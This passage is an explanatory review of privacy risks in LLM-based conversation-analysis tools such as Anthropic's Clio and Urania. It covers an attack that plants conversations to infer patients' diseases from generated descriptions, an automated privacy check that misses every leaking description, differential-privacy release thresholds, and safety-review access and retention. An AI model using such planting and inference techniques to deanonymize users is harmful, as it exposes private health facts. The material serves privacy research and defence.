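In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether outsiders could recover private facts from Clio's descriptions. They ran a local copy of Clio on 1,000 public conversations, plus artificial medical chats and conversations planted by an attacker. The attacker knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to identify the disease. A language model given only these facts guessed correctly 22% of the time. Adding Clio's output raised this to 39% when Clio used Claude models and to 81% when it used Qwen models.

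A more cautious attacker named a disease only when a description clearly contained one. With Claude models, this attacker answered for 17% of patients and was right every time. In a larger test with 100,000 conversations and five known symptoms, the attacker still identified the disease of 2% of patients without error. Across all the models, Clio's final privacy check flagged none of the 163 descriptions that had revealed a disease, and it gave more than half of them the best possible rating.

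Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how three outside research groups each used it to study about 250,000 conversations. They saw only descriptions and totals, which the company later published. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from these results and failed. They did link one description to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

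The Imperial researchers worked only from published results, while the attacker in Annamalai and colleagues' study planted conversations. Anthropic considers planting possible but impractical, because an attacker wouldn't know which period the study covered, and the company's random sampling would exclude most planted conversations. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers or their acquaintances may know about a study in advance, and that some attackers can create very large numbers of conversations.

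Random sampling helps protect a chosen person from attack. If a study uses one conversation in a thousand, it has a 99.9% chance of leaving out the conversation the attacker wants. Sampling doesn't protect people whose conversations are selected. A larger minimum group size makes it harder for an attacker to fill a group with fake accounts, but it can't ensure that the other accounts in a group belong to real people.

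Totals can also reveal numbers the company left out. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70% of users showed low frustration and 29% medium. The one remaining user must have shown high frustration, even if the company hides that category for being too small. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy violation unless it exposes something about an identifiable person or group.

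Other companies' published studies rely on similar protections. Annamalai and colleagues describe a Microsoft system for health conversations that works much like Clio. OpenAI removes identifying details, sorts conversations into fixed categories and publishes only results that combine data from 100 users. Google also removes personal details before assigning categories. Annamalai and colleagues argue that all three systems could leak private information, but they did not attack any of them.

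### Summaries with differential privacy

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system like Clio that satisfies differential privacy. Urania chooses the centres of its groups with a private algorithm, adds noise to the size of each group and skips groups that appear too small. For each sampled conversation, a language model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a language model writes each group's description from the most common keywords without seeing any conversation. This last step is post-processing, so the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on whether the language model follows instructions.

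The table shows how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. The total ε is the sum of the ε values for all the steps, including the choice of the keyword list.

| Total ε | Share of topics covered |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

Even at ε = 5, which is still weak protection, Urania missed most topics. It produced 300 groups, compared with about 3,700 at ε = 17. Descriptions also became vaguer. When a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the non-private system put the conversation under Russian language support, while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A language model nevertheless preferred Urania's summaries in 62% to 70% of comparisons. This is weak evidence that they are useful, since both systems scored below 1.4 out of 5 when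 the model rated them separately.

Liu and colleagues also tried to detect whether a sensitive conversation was in a set of 100. Their attack had an AUC of 53% against Urania and 58% against the non-private system. With 200 runs, each figure has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the test doesn't show that Urania was safer.

Annamalai and colleagues' attack gives better evidence. When Clio used Claude models, every disease the cautious attacker named was correct. Against Urania, 48% were correct at ε = 25 and 65% at ε = 50. Noise sometimes added an unrelated disease to a description, so the attacker could no longer rely on the descriptions. But ε = 25 allows one conversation to change the probability of an output by a factor of about 70 billion, so the proof guarantees almost nothing at this setting. The guarantee also covers only a single conversation, not everything one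 user wrote.

### Why rare harms disappear

Suppose a chatbot has begun to recommend a dangerous combination of drugs, and the problem appears in five users' conversations. A private system that discovers categories from the data has to hide the names of very rare ones, because the name alone could expose someone. Urania's method for building keyword lists counts how many users have each keyword, adds noise and releases the keyword only if the result exceeds

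τ = (1/ε) · ln((e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/((e^ε + 1)δ)), rounded up.

The noise is a whole number between −τ and τ, and values further from zero are less likely. If each user contributes one category, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸, then τ is 18. These are the resulting probabilities of release:

| Users with the problem | Probability of release |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 in a billion |
| 5 | 6 in 10 million |
| 10 | 0.009% |
| 15 | 1.3% |
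| 19 | 73% |
| 22 | 98.7% |

A better algorithm would hardly help. The system can't discover a problem that nobody has, so the bound from the hospital's scheduling problem applies. If k users have the problem, the probability of releasing it is at most δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). For five users, this is about 9 in 10 million. *TraVaS* (2022) cites a proof of which rule releases the most categories under (ε, δ)-DP, and *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy* (2026) studies the best rule under a related definition of privacy.

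The threshold rises quickly when users contribute more than once. If each user can contribute to five categories, a category needs about 90 users. If the company publishes a report every week for a year and wants a total ε of 1 for each user, a category needs about 920 users in a week.

A list of harms written in advance makes rare problems easier to find. The names on the list are public, so the company can release a noisy count for every item, including those that nobody reported. Suppose it adds Laplace noise at ε = 1 and investigates any count above 3. It would then investigate a harm with five cases 93% of the time and a harm with no cases 2.5% of the time, so a list of 1,000 harms would produce about 25 false alarms. But this works only for harms that someone has thought of, and Anthropic built Clio largely to find harms that nobody had thought of.

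### Acting on one conversation

Differential privacy limits what a system releases, but not what an automatic check may read. A classifier can examine a single conversation, detect a dangerous drug combination and warn that user immediately, even if nobody else has the problem. Joint differential privacy allows this kind of warning.

The classifier must not depend on other users' private conversations, or its decisions could leak them, as the query filters did. Its developers could train it on public or artificial examples, or use differentially private training. The result also has to stay between the system and the user. If the company changes the chatbot for everyone after one warning, or tells its staff about the case, joint DP no longer covers that information.

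Checking each conversation separately can't find every kind of abuse. In the spam operation that Clio uncovered, the individual conversations looked harmless. But such operations often involve many accounts, so a private summary across accounts could still reveal the pattern. The company could then write a classifier for that pattern and run it on each account separately. The summary would protect ordinary users' privacy, and staff would examine only the accounts that the classifier flagged.

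### Access, retention and trust

Investigating a flagged account usually means that someone reads its conversations. Anthropic's rules on access depend on the purpose. *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says that Clio's research version gives employees no access to raw conversations. Tamkin and colleagues say that, for safety work, a small number of authorized staff may read flagged conversations in a secure environment. When outside studies reveal misuse, Anthropic gives the aggregated results to its safety team.

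When staff read the conversations that a classifier flags, the classifier's accuracy determines how many innocent people are affected. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of these but also flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of a million conversations, it flags 90 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. If staff read every flagged conversation, about 11 in 12 will be harmless. A more accurate classifier would improve both privacy and safety.

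Removing the human reader would keep staff from seeing those conversations, but the classifier's mistakes would then affect users directly. Tamkin and colleagues wrote in their 2024 paper that Anthropic did not automatically ban or restrict accounts based on Clio's groups alone, because some members of a suspicious group may have done nothing wrong.

Safety investigations also give companies a reason to keep conversations. A live check can run before a conversation is deleted, but staff can't go back to a deleted conversation when they learn about a new kind of abuse. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes groups that misused its models between December 2025 and August 2026. Linking an account to a group's earlier activity requires some record of that activity. The longer a company keeps such records, the more a data breach or court order could expose. Adding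 noise to published summaries doesn't protect the stored originals.

Some customers have agreements under which Anthropic doesn't retain their data. Tamkin and colleagues exclude certain accounts from safety analysis, including those of trusted organizations with such agreements. These customers get more privacy, but Anthropic has to rely on live checks or on the customers themselves to prevent abuse.

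Users can't easily verify how a company handles their conversations internally. The Imperial College audit examined the results that Anthropic shared with outside researchers. The audit's privacy standard explicitly excludes the company's internal use of the tool, its general handling of user data and the security of its computers. Safety investigations are part of that internal use, so the audit did not cover the staff who can link a conversation to an account.
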